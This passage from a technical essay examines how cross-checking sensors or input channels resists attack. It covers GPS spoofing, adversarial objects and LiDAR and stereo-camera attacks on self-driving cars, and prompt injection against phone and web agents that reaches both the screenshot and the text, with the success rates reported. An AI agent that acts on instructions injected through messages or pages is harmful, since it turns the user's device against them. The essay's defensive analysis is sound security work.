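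new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P ÷ (P + R)

*P* is the uncertainty of the filter's prediction and *R* is the uncertainty of the measurement, both expressed as variances. If *P* is much larger than *R*, *K* is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement.

The filter also rejects measurements that differ too much from its prediction. It does so when

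(measurement − prediction)² ÷ (P + R) > 3.841

This limit corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. The test resembles a cross-channel check, but compares each sensor with the fused estimate instead of with another sensor.

That difference matters when the filter is uncertain. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 metres for the filter's prediction and 0.1 metres for both the satellite and LiDAR positions. The filter will accept a satellite position up to 1 metre from its prediction. It therefore accepts a false position 0.9 metres to the left of the prediction, and because *K* is 0.96, the estimate moves left by 0.87 metres.

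The filter's position estimate now has a standard deviation of only about 0.1 metres, and the filter rejects any measurement more than 0.27 metres from that estimate. When the LiDAR gives the true position, the filter discards it as an error, so the spoofed channel now controls the estimate.

Shen and colleagues call this a take-over, and it doesn't always happen. They first looked for the largest error that spoofing could cause at different points in a real drive, and 71% of the results were below 50 centimetres. Pushing a car off the road takes an error of more than 90 centimetres, and putting it in the oncoming lane takes 2.4 metres. Fusion therefore provided some protection. But at a few points the error grew exponentially, because sensor noise and imprecise calculations had made the filter's position estimate uncertain.

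Their attack, FusionRipper, exploited those moments. The simulated attacker followed the victim in another car, knew the victim's position and controlled only its satellite readings. Shen and colleagues tested the attack on recordings of six real drives. With up to two minutes available and the best settings for each recording, the attack moved the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

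A real attacker wouldn't know the best settings in advance. When Shen and colleagues selected the settings beforehand, the success rates fell to 84% and 81%. They also simulated imprecise spoofing and the car's steering response, and each changed the success rate by less than 4%. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about attacks on fused positioning, because real spoofing is often accurate only to within metres and the attacker has to sustain it. The recordings don't show how often such an attack would work on the road.

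The later paper *The Ghost Navigator* tested real positioning software, including Apollo's, and found that spoofing was more likely to succeed when a car accelerated from a standstill or cruised at high speed.

Obstacle detection doesn't necessarily prevent these accidents. In the designs that Shen and colleagues describe, the perception software detects obstacles, and only the positioning software determines whether the car has left its lane. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* proposes lane detection as a defence. If the camera shows the car moving towards a lane marking while the fused position places it in the middle of the lane, the mismatch is evidence that the position is wrong.

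A builder can also compare the satellite position with the LiDAR position before fusing them. In the example, the two are 0.9 metres apart and their combined noise is 0.14 metres, so the discrepancy score is about 6. That would raise an alarm even though the filter's own test accepted the false position. The advantage will often be smaller in practice, because a poor LiDAR match can be part of why the filter's estimate is uncertain, and the check must then allow a larger difference.

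### Why a fusion model can follow one sensor

Fusion for detecting objects has a similar weakness. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) describes two common designs. One uses fixed rules to combine the objects each sensor detects. The other uses a neural network to combine the sensors' data, sometimes before detecting objects in either sensor's data. Both designs assume that at least one sensor will usually be reliable, but a reliable sensor helps only if the software relies on it.

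A neural network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor. That data may contain many scenes in which only one sensor detects an object clearly, such as a dark-clothed pedestrian at night. A network that always required both sensors to agree would miss such pedestrians, so training rewards it for sometimes relying on one sensor alone. An attacker can exploit this by giving one sensor equally convincing false evidence. Training on ordinary drives does little to teach the network that a sensor's readings may be manipulated as well as noisy.

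The damage also depends on which sensor the network relies on most, apparently the camera in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

An attacker may be able to cause errors by delaying a sensor's data, without falsifying it. Some attacks produce data that takes unusually long to process, so the fused estimate combines a current reading from one sensor with an old one from another. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by delaying the LiDAR data by one second in recorded drives. BEVFusion, a widely used model that fuses camera and LiDAR data, put some objects in the wrong place and missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. Earlier attacks had caused delays of more than 8 seconds in some cases. Comparing the two readings' time stamps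 before fusion would reveal a delay of this size, provided the time stamps record when the sensor took the reading, not when the software finished processing it.

Errors in the vehicle's own position can spread in the same way. In another trial on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues shifted the position by less than a metre. This displaced every other vehicle's track, and the software wrongly predicted that one vehicle would accelerate towards the car. A camera and a LiDAR on the same car could still agree with each other, because the software interprets both from the same wrong position.

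### When two cameras agree on the wrong distance

A stereo camera contains a comparison of its own. It takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and software looks for the same detail in both. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the pictures:

distance = focal length × spacing between cameras ÷ difference in position

If the true difference is 8 pixels but the software matches the wrong detail and gets 12, a car 12 metres away will appear to be 8 metres away. Repeating patterns make this mistake more likely because one stripe looks much like the next. Both cameras record the pattern correctly, and the error occurs when the software matches the two pictures.

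Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can use such patterns to control the distance the software calculates. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The weakness affected traditional matching software and neural networks. They also tested the attack on a second commercial camera and on a model that fuses stereo images with LiDAR.

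The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving system. The attack also worked at up to 40 kilometres per hour, but only in a simulator.

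A persistence rule that waits for a full second of disagreement would raise its alarm only after the car had started to brake.

Existing defences didn't stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose one based on the similarity scores the software already calculates when it matches the two pictures. An ordinary object should have one clear best match, but a repeating pattern may have several that score almost equally well, which is a sign that the distance is unreliable. The traditional software can then avoid choosing a wrong match, while the neural networks need changes to the model itself.

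This defence also helps when there is no attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error. It detects that the stereo distance is ambiguous but doesn't supply the right one. An independent sensor such as LiDAR or radar could supply it, and an error of 12 metres would be far larger than the normal disagreement between such sensors.

Other researchers have attacked the sensors directly. A team from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec 2026, a vehicle security conference. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to stick a specific kind of tape over the LiDAR or the camera. This requires physical access, but both sensors are on the outside of the car, and few owners check them for tape.

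If the tape shifts everything that one sensor detects in the same direction, a geometric check should find the same offset for every object. A camera knocked out of position produces the same pattern, so software that recalibrates automatically might correct for the shift and remove the evidence. Someone should inspect the sensor before a sudden change in calibration is accepted.

### What researchers have tested on real vehicles

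Tests on a real vehicle give stronger evidence than tests on recorded data, but how the false readings reached the software also matters. In *PhySense*, for example, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) used both datasets and real driving to test a defence that reasons about consistency, and they report that it also resisted adaptive attacks. The table compares the settings of several tests.

| Work | Setting |
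|---|---|
| Quinonez and colleagues (SAVIOR) | Small drone, model car and simulator; added software replaced the sensor readings |
| Dash and colleagues | Real drone and rover; simulators |
| *That Person Moves Like a Car* (PercepGuard) | Recorded and simulated data; real-world tests with displayed and projected patterns |
| Yu and colleagues (PhySense) | Datasets; real driving |
| Shen and colleagues (FusionRipper) | Recordings of six real drives |
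| Zhang and colleagues (delayed data, position errors and changed labels) | Recorded drives |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues (stereo cameras) | Real vehicle and sensors at a test facility; simulator for higher speeds |

Replacing a sensor reading in software gives the attacker complete control over its value. This makes it a demanding test of whether a check detects false values, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could produce those values with a laser or a radio transmitter. It can also omit side effects of a physical attack, such as noise or lost signals, that would make the attack easier to detect.

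Recorded drives also don't change in response to the car's braking or steering, so researchers have to simulate what the sensors would have registered next. This limitation matters most for temporal and dynamic checks, which depend on how the vehicle responds.

Test software may also lack safeguards that a real driving system has. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Apollo, which smooths the tracks of other vehicles and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack relied on small errors that made a parked car seem about to move, but Apollo wouldn't have predicted that it would move. An attack that succeeds against a few connected models may therefore fail against a complete system. A check can also behave differently in a complete system, because smoothing may remove the sudden movements that the check uses to recognise a false object.

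## Attacks that corrupt both channels

A cross-channel check raises no alarm when both channels support the same false conclusion. Researchers have produced such agreement by placing one object that misleads two sensors, putting a false reading where the other sensor can't contradict it, inserting two matching false signals, or writing content that reaches an agent as both text and image. The attacks vary widely in difficulty, and some were tested under much more realistic conditions than others.

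### One object that both sensors miss

An object's shape affects both camera and LiDAR data, whereas stickers and paint can mislead a camera but barely affect a LiDAR. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) exploits this with a slightly misshapen object, such as a worn-looking traffic cone, left in the middle of a lane. The car's software fails to detect the object, so the car drives into it. The attacker controls only the object, but has full knowledge of the car's perception software and has recorded camera and LiDAR data on the same road.

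In the main experiment, Cao and colleagues digitally added a cone, a toy car or a bench to 100 recorded driving scenes. They tested detection models from Baidu's Apollo and YOLO v3, a widely used image detector. The models detected every normal object but missed the altered cones and benches in every scene and the altered toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes. An attempt counted as successful only if both the camera model and the LiDAR model missed the object, so no rule for combining their results could have detected it.

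A check that compares the two lists of detected objects would find no mismatch, because the cone is on neither list. Both sensors recorded the cone correctly, and the error arose in the neural networks that interpreted the data. The errors were therefore not independent, even though the sensors use different physics and separate networks. Ordinary damage to the cone is unlikely to have the same effect, since random shape changes of about the same size hid it in only 8% of scenes.

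Cao and colleagues also tested printed objects and a complete driving system:

| Test | Camera | LiDAR | Result with the altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Object added digitally | Object added digitally | Both models missed it in at least 91% of scenes |
| Printed 75-centimetre cube on a road | None | Real, on a vehicle | Model missed it in 107 of 108 scans |
| Printed cone at about one-seventh scale, in a laboratory | Real (a phone) | Real | Both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions |
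| Complete Apollo system in a simulator | Simulated | Simulated | Car hit it in all 100 runs |

In the simulator, the car stopped for a normal cone every time. In the laboratory, the models detected a normal cone at 19 of the 20 positions.

No test combined a full-size object, both real sensors and a moving car. The laboratory tests only covered positions equivalent to a cone 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, so they don't show whether a real cone would stay hidden as a car approached from farther away. The attacker's need for detailed knowledge is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because Apollo's software is public and objects designed for one set of models fooled other sets about 75% of the time.

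The systems in these tests combined the two sensors' results by fixed rules. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), which also used driving datasets, tested a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data inside a neural network and found it vulnerable to an object placed on the roof of a vehicle. The attack sometimes made the detector report distant objects that weren't there, and defences had trouble correcting these errors. The fusion itself was part of the cause, because it matched some image pixels to the wrong LiDAR points.

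Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make such attacks harder, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on camera, LiDAR and radar together that uses a single type of cheap object. On a real autonomous-vehicle testbed, two small objects continuously hid another vehicle from the perception system. This test is stronger physical evidence than a miniature cone in a laboratory. It shows that a third sensor doesn't rule out the attack, but results from one testbed can't show how often the attack would work on other cars.

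Defences that work on the sensor data have helped only partly. The best one Cao and colleagues tried, smoothing the data before detection, left normal cones detectable but lowered the attack success rate only to 66% against an attacker who hadn't prepared for it.

### A false distance that the camera can't contradict

An attacker can also make the channels agree by corrupting only one of them. Hallyburton and colleagues did this by adding false LiDAR points in line with a real vehicle, which exploits the same blind spot as in the linear model. They call this the *frustum attack* because an object's outline in the camera image shows only that the object is somewhere inside a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off.

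Hallyburton and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses a laser to add points to a car's LiDAR data but can't touch the camera and doesn't know what software the car uses. The attacker needs only the approximate position of a real vehicle. They simulated more than 75 million of these attacks on recorded scenes, using seven detection algorithms. For nearly every vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of the number of added points and their distance created a false object. In one example, the software reported a real car at the false position even though the true position had more than ten times as many points.

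These results aren't directly comparable with the success rate of simple spoofing, which is under 5% against most fusion algorithms. That rate covers many attempts, while the figure for the frustum attack counts a vehicle as vulnerable if any attempt on it worked. An attacker on the road might not make the right choice on the first try.

The attack can also pass a check for plausible movement. In a simulated scene at an intersection, the attacker moved the false points towards the victim in ten steps over two seconds. Tracking software that rejects implausible jumps accepted eight of the ten positions, then predicted a collision in about a second. In a motorway scene, one second of false points made the vehicle ahead appear to accelerate away, which could cause a following car on cruise control to speed up.

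Comparing the camera with the LiDAR doesn't help much here. The LIFE defence checks for a match in the camera's view, and the false points have one. Hallyburton and colleagues argued this from LIFE's design without measuring it, but LIFE's developers had already reported that it can miss false points behind or very near real objects.

The physical evidence is limited. Hallyburton and colleagues used a real laser to place points at chosen distances behind a car, but the laser and the victim's LiDAR were both stationary. Hitting a moving car's sensor would require tracking equipment that nobody had fully demonstrated. The team also got Apollo to brake for a false object in a simulator, but they had added the points to recorded data beforehand.

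### Two false signals that match

*Cross-Modal Phantom* describes an attacker who corrupts the camera and the LiDAR separately. The attacker stands near the road, projects an infrared pattern that creates a false object in the camera image, and injects matching points into the LiDAR data. The attacker doesn't know the car's software, but has estimated how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other.

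Khan tested the attack on recorded data without building either device. A program pasted a phantom car or pedestrian into the camera images of 400 recorded scenes and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes (176 of the 200 with a car and 166 of the 200 with a pedestrian). Khan copied the phantoms from real objects elsewhere in the same dataset, so the experiment shows how a detector responds to nearly perfect false signals, but not whether anyone could produce them. It left out sunlight, movement and timing errors, all of which would make the physical attack harder.

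The false camera images may have had no effect. Khan describes a system that attaches information from the image to each LiDAR point before detecting objects. But the only detector Khan names for the experiment is a pre-trained PointPillars. Hallyburton and colleagues list PointPillars as a LiDAR-only detector, and they deceived it with false LiDAR points alone. Khan doesn't explain how the detector received the image information or whether it had been trained to use that information.

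Khan reports no control with false LiDAR points and unaltered images, and none with only the images altered. The first would have shown whether the detector reports just as many phantoms without the false images, in which case those images contributed nothing. The 85.5% success rate is therefore weak evidence that agreement between the channels deceived the detector. It may only repeat the earlier finding that false points deceive a detector that relies on LiDAR.

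Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. For an attack to succeed, the detector had to give the phantom a confidence score above 0.5, and half of the accepted phantom pedestrians scored 0.56 or less.

### One author writing both channels

Agents that read screens are much easier to attack in this way. A phone agent often receives a screenshot and a text description of the same screen. Someone who sends the user a message writes to both channels, because the message's words appear in both the screenshot and the description.

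*MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps an attacker. The attacker controlled only outside content, such as messages, emails, posts and web pages, and couldn't change the user's request or the agent's own instructions. The 108 test cases paired each of nine ordinary tasks with each of 12 harmful goals. The researchers ran them on an emulated Android phone and checked the phone's state to see whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

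In 30 of the 108 cases, the attack failed when the instruction appeared only in the text or only in the image, but succeeded when it appeared in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image ties the instruction to what is on the screen, while the text makes it easy to act on.

A simpler explanation would be that the agent had received the instruction twice. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction within a single channel, using Gemini-2.5-Flash:

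| Where the instruction appeared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Text, once | 68.8% |
| Text, twice | 72.9% |
| Image, twice | 27.8% |
| Text and image, once each | 85.4% |

Repetition alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. But the test covered only four of the nine tasks, with 12 cases each, so the difference between 72.9% and 85.4% is six cases out of 48. The count of 30 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many cases went the other way, since an agent may act differently each time it runs. Wang and colleagues don't say which model that count comes from.

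Vulnerability varied with the model and with the framework, the software that turned the model into an agent. In one framework, attacks succeeded in 78% of the 108 cases with Gemini-2.5-Flash and in 24% with the newer Gemini-3-Flash. In another, they succeeded in 70% and 55%. Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped little. For one model, the best of five such defences lowered the success rate from 83% to 70%, a difference that could be due to chance.

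Wang and colleagues list consistency checks between image and text among the defences that phone agents need. Such a check would not detect the attack they tested, because both channels contained the same instruction. Malicious text in plain view on a web page passes a comparison with the rendered image for the same reason. Two of their other suggestions, filtering content by its source and verifying the agent's actions against the state of the phone, are more promising here because they don't depend on disagreement between the channels.

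Manipulated channels can even match better than untampered ones. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested a set of attacks called HAM3 on a team of AI agents that answer questions about pictures. In some of these attacks, the attacker altered the picture, the accompanying text or both. The researchers measured agreement by the similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the text:

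| Input | Average agreement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 15.8% | – |
| Picture altered | 17.7% | 40.7% |
| Picture and text altered | 20.4% | 42.9% |

Untampered pairs have low similarity scores because each question concerns only a small part of the picture. If a check raised an alarm whenever similarity was low, the manipulated pairs would look less suspicious on average than the untampered ones. FlowGuard's redundancy measure had the same problem with some jailbreaks.

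The increase from 15.8% to 20.4% is small, and averages don't show how much the scores of manipulated and untampered pairs overlap. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement only to describe the attacks and did not test it as a defence. Altering both channels gave the attacker only a modest advantage. It was the most successful attack in 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning method, but never beat the better single-channel attack by more than 7 percentage points. In one combination, it did 8.5 points worse.

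In 59% of the failures caused by altered inputs, multiple agents gave the same wrong answer or wrong answers that were consistent with each other. The agents were all working from the same manipulated material, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between two channels is evidence only as far as it would be hard to fake. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

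odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree | untampered) ÷ P(agree | manipulated)

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is manipulated, and that the channels agree for 98% of untampered inputs but only 5% of manipulated ones. Agreement then multiplies the odds that an input is untampered by about 20 (0.98/0.05). Of the inputs that pass the check, only about one in 20,000 is manipulated.

Now suppose the attacker writes both channels, so that manipulated channels also agree 98% of the time. The check is working as designed, but a pass doesn't change the chance that this attacker manipulated the input, which remains one in 1,000.

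The probability that manipulated channels agree depends on who is attacking and what resources they have, so it can't be read from a sensor's data sheet.

### The cost of coordination on a road and on a web page

The published attacks demand very different things of the attacker:

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | What the attacker has to do on site | Timing between channels |
|---|---|---|---|
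| One misshapen object | The perception software, or something similar | Leave the object in the road | None needed |
| False distance | Roughly where a real vehicle is | Keep a laser aimed at the victim's LiDAR | None needed |
| Two false signals | How the car's camera and LiDAR are positioned | Keep two devices aimed at a moving car | Both signals within the same fraction of a second |
| One message or web page | What the agent is likely to read | Nothing | The phone or browser handles it |

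Coordinating two false signals on a road is hard. Khan notes that a LiDAR of the kind used in the test takes about 100 milliseconds per scan, and that both signals have to arrive in time for the software to combine them. The attacker also has to keep correcting the signals' positions as the car moves, and bright sunlight can weaken the infrared pattern. Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that could fool both sensors, partly because separate attacks would have needed precise synchronisation, cost more and been easier to notice. Guesmi and Shafique also observe that using a separate method for each sensor makes an attack more complex and expensive.

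A misshapen object needs no synchronisation, but designing one takes expertise. Later attackers need much less expertise, because they can print copies of a design that works. Someone still has to put each copy on a road, where a driver or road worker may remove it.

On a web page, the attacker writes a one-sentence instruction and the browser produces the matching text and image. The same sentence can reach every agent that opens the page, without further effort from the attacker or anyone being nearby. Showing the instruction in only one channel would take more effort, because the attacker would have to hide it from the other.

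Defenders can reply that a check is worth having even if some attackers can beat it. Without one, an attacker can choose whichever channel is easiest to corrupt. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked camera-LiDAR fusion models through the camera alone because cameras are cheaper to attack. A check that detects conflicts between the LiDAR data and the camera image would force that attacker to corrupt the LiDAR too, or to find a false image consistent with the LiDAR data. Using more equipment or spending longer beside a road also gives people more chance to notice the attacker.

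To see how much this reply matters, suppose in the earlier example that only one attacker in ten can coordinate both channels, and that the other nine still get the channels to agree 5% of the time. Manipulated channels then agree about 14% of the time, and about one in 6,800 inputs that pass the check is manipulated, compared with one in 1,000 without the check.

If the nine attackers who can't coordinate changes to both channels give up, manipulated inputs fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and almost all of those that remain will pass the check. Agreement between the channels is then no longer evidence that an input is genuine, but the check is still deterring nine in ten attacks. If a builder later removed it because it never caught anything, single-channel attacks would become worthwhile again.

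Cross-checking works much better for cars than for web pages. Comparing a page's text with its screenshot makes it harder to hide an instruction, but an attacker can leave the instruction visible so that it appears in both. Agreement is hard to fake only if the second channel comes from someone other than the page's author, as a company's own payment records do.

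## What an agent should do when channels disagree

A disagreement between two channels usually doesn't show which one is false. The agent still has to respond, and every possible response works against some attacks and helps others.

### The available responses

The agent can trust the channel that is harder for an attacker to reach. This works well when the access table shows a large difference, as between a web page and the company's own payment records. It works less well for sensors, because fog may have just degraded the one that is hardest to attack.

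When channels disagree, an agent can act on the more cautious reading without deciding which channel is false. For a car, that usually means braking if either sensor reports an obstacle. But an attacker who controls one sensor can then make the car brake at will. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the same attacker can hide a real one.

| Rule | Can one corrupted sensor force braking? | Can one corrupted sensor hide an obstacle? |
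|---|---|---|
| Brake if either of two sensors reports an obstacle | Yes | No |
| Brake only if both do | No | Yes |
| Brake if at least two of three do | No | No |

The last rule works only if three sensors can all detect the obstacle and the attacker can reach only one of them. It also isn't always clear which reading is the cautious one. Pushing the nose down is the cautious response to a stall, but it was wrong for the A321 because the wing wasn't stalling.

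The agent can also wait for an alarm before consulting a third source. For example, it might compare a supplier's new bank details with last year's invoices. This adds little work, since most inputs never raise an alarm, but the third source has to be independent of the first two and quick enough to check before the agent has to act.

Slowing down gives the agent time to collect more evidence and limits the harm if the more dangerous reading is true. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 30 to 20 metres per second cuts it by more than half. Stopping gives the agent even more time, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

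Asking a person works well when the action can wait. The person needs to see what both channels show, since someone who sees only the rendered page can't notice text hidden in the file. People who get too many of these requests may start approving them without reading them.

Finally, the agent can drop the suspect channel and carry on. It needs some evidence of which channel is false, such as a sudden change in that channel's readings. If it guesses wrong, it discards the only accurate reading, which is what the attacker wanted. Even if it guesses right, an agent with two channels can't cross-check the remaining one until the dropped one returns.

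### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla avoids conflicts between types of sensor by using only cameras. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive suggested that self-driving cars should include LiDAR because it now cost only $500. Teslarati reported that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, replied that LiDAR and radar reduce safety. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked, as quoted in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025). He called the problem "sensor contention" and said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to improve safety.

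In the FusionRipper attack, a false satellite position could make fusion software reject a correct LiDAR position. Even Electrek, which accuses Musk of lying, agrees that badly combined sensor data makes autonomous driving harder. But removing a sensor ends the disagreement without correcting the error, because a car with only cameras relies on them even when they are wrong.

Musk's earlier position was narrower. In 2021, he told Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, in private messages that radar had begun to add more noise than information. But he also wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and claimed that no such radar existed. Lambert replied with examples, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now uses six high-resolution radars on each car. On this account, the dispute is partly about whether the second sensor is good enough. InsideEVs' *Elon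 Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* cites a Washington Post report that Tesla engineers had warned against removing radar.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that safe driving at scale needs cameras, LiDAR and radar together, because each has strengths the others lack. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that a car with only cameras could roughly match human drivers. In Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), Dolgov argues that such a car's safety would stop improving before it was safe enough to drive with no one behind the wheel.

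Dolgov's examples include a dust storm in Phoenix in which LiDAR identified a pedestrian whom the cameras could barely see. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes videos in which people were about to enter the road and Waymo's LiDAR detected them before the cameras did. Waymo chose these examples, so they show that such cases occur, but not how common they are or how often an extra sensor caused a mistake.

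Some engineers outside both companies side with Waymo. Reza Hoseinnezhad, who studies sensor fusion, says in RMIT's *Tesla under US road safety investigation ahead of 2026 fully driverless vehicles* that camera-only cars lack critical redundancy. Electrek reports that the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain answered Musk's question by arguing that no sensor has to win, because every sensor has some error and fusion produces a better estimate than any one of them. His argument holds for ordinary noise but is less reassuring about an attack, because averaging in a false reading makes the estimate worse.

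*Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* takes a position between the two sides. More sensors provide redundancy only if the car can detect a failure, keep performing its task afterwards, and avoid causes that disable several sensors at once. A list of a car's sensors also isn't enough to show that camera-only driving is unsafe.

Crash records could help decide the matter, but Tesla's record is still short. In August 2026, Carscoops reported that Waymo had driven 220 million miles without a human driver and Tesla had driven 380,000. If neither fleet had ever had a certain kind of serious crash, Waymo's record would rule out, with about 95% confidence, a rate above one per 73 million miles, while Tesla's would rule out only a rate above one per 127,000 miles.

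Even with equal mileage, the two companies would differ in software and cities as well as sensors. A more direct test would train one company's software with and without LiDAR and run both versions on the same drives. It would also help to know how often each sensor was right when they disagreed. Musk has said that Tesla's safety improved after it dropped radar, but a comparison over time also reflects every other change to the software.

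None of this evidence would show which design better resists deliberate attack. Waymo says it uses extra sensors to handle conditions such as rain, fog, glare and darkness, and Musk objects to the confusion that arises when sensors disagree in ordinary driving. Leaving out LiDAR prevents attackers from spoofing it, but also removes a check on patterns projected in front of the cameras. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's planned Cybercab as having eight cameras. Comparing their images can reveal a fault in one camera, but darkness or a well-placed pattern could affect several at once. Comparing the two designs would require running the same range of attacks against complete cars of both kinds.

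### When the attacker wants the alarm

If an agent's response to an alarm is itself harmful, an attacker can do damage without getting the agent to accept a false input. Cross-checking means an attacker must coordinate false inputs across channels to make a car accept a phantom as real. But if the car brakes whenever its sensors disagree, a phantom in one channel is enough to stop it. That phantom can be much cruder than the projected pattern that triggered emergency braking, which had to fool the car's depth software.

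The same applies to other agents. If a delivery robot's only response to conflicting sensors is to stop, anyone who can keep one sensor in conflict with the others can hold the robot in place. A drone that lands when its position sources conflict may land in water or on a crowd. A seller could leave a comment with hidden text on a competitor's product page. A shopping agent that abandons every page that triggers an alarm would then never buy from that competitor.

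A narrower response limits what the attacker gains. The shopping agent could ignore the suspicious comment and still read the price, and the robot could move slowly using its remaining sensors. Repeated alarms at the same place are worth investigating as a possible attack, even if each one looks like an ordinary fault.

Frequent alarms can also make people distrust the check. An attacker who causes harmless alarms for a week may lead operators to raise the threshold or switch the check off.

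### Reversible and irreversible actions

How much suspicion justifies a pause depends on what the agent is about to do. If pausing always prevents the harm, the agent should pause when

chance of manipulation > cost of pausing ÷ loss if the input is false

Suppose asking the user takes $1 worth of their time. If a false input would spoil a draft email that takes $2 worth of time to fix, the agent should ask only when the chance of manipulation exceeds 50%. For an irreversible $2,000 payment, it should ask when the chance exceeds 0.05%.

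In the earlier example, one input in 1,000 was manipulated, and the channels disagreed for 95% of manipulated inputs and 2% of untampered ones. With those figures, the agent should respond as follows:

| Result of the check | Chance of manipulation | Draft email | $2,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels disagree | 4.5% | Continue | Ask |
| Channels agree | 0.005% | Continue | Continue |
| Channels agree, but the attacker writes both | 0.1% | Continue | Ask |

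The same alarm is therefore enough reason for the agent to ask before making a payment, but not before writing a draft. A builder can apply this by setting a lower discrepancy-score threshold for payments than for drafts. No threshold helps in the last row, where the agent should confirm the payment no matter how well the channels match.

An agent can delay an irreversible action to allow time to consult another source and cancel if necessary. For example, it might hold an outgoing email for ten minutes or schedule a payment for the next day.

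When a car's sensors disagree, braking hard and carrying on can both cause irreversible harm. Braking hard may cause a rear-end collision, and carrying on may kill a pedestrian. Easing off the accelerator carries little risk, so weak evidence can justify it while the car takes more readings. Hard braking needs stronger evidence, but not certainty, because carrying on may be worse.

### Using scans from neighbouring cars

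One published method uses other cars as the third source and then restricts where the car can drive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, considered an attacker who uses a laser to add false points to one car's LiDAR data. The points may create an obstacle that doesn't exist or block the view of a real one. The method works as follows:

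1. The car marks the ground that each detected obstacle covers, along with the ground hidden behind it.
2. It requests LiDAR scans and positions from nearby cars and marks their obstacles in the same way.
3. If its own obstacle extends outside the areas that a neighbour marked, it treats the obstacle as false. If the obstacle lies entirely inside them, it treats it as real.
4. It applies a similar test to points that its detector didn't recognise as objects, which may be hiding something.
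5. It keeps only the ground that both cars marked as the unsafe area.
6. The controller plans a path that stays out of that area.

Two scans are enough to identify the false one here, though they normally would not be, because the attack always adds points. The scan with an obstacle that the other lacks must therefore be false. For the same reason, a pedestrian concealed by false points is still in the area behind them, so the car continues to treat that ground as unsafe.

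The controller also limits how quickly the car can approach the unsafe area:

next margin ≥ (1 − γ) × current margin

The margin is the car's distance from the area, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2 and the margin is 5 metres, the margin must be at least 4 metres at the next step. The car can keep moving but has to approach more slowly as the margin shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with two cars 20 metres apart. They ran one scene without an attack, one with a false obstacle, and two in which false points hid a pedestrian. The method classified all four correctly. It removed the false obstacle, so the car had no reason to brake, and it kept the ground around the hidden pedestrian off limits. In a separate run, the controller steered the car around an unsafe area.

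Four scenes illustrate the method but are too few to estimate its error rate. The method assumes that at most one attack occurs, that the laser reaches only one LiDAR, and that the cars know their own positions. It also needs a neighbour with a view of the same ground. Either car can clear ground that the other marked, so a neighbour could erase a real obstacle if it transmitted a false scan of an empty road or if its LiDAR missed a small object.

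### Limiting what untrusted content can cause

Some researchers argue that an agent's safety shouldn't depend on detecting manipulation. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) substitute labelled blanks for comments, reviews and other content that a site's owner can't vouch for. The agent sees that a review exists but never reads it.

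If the agent needs information from blanked-out text, it sends a question to a second, isolated model. That model reads the text but can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An instruction to visit another site doesn't fit any of these forms, so it can't reach the agent. This protects against malicious comments in plain view, which a comparison of text and screenshot doesn't catch.

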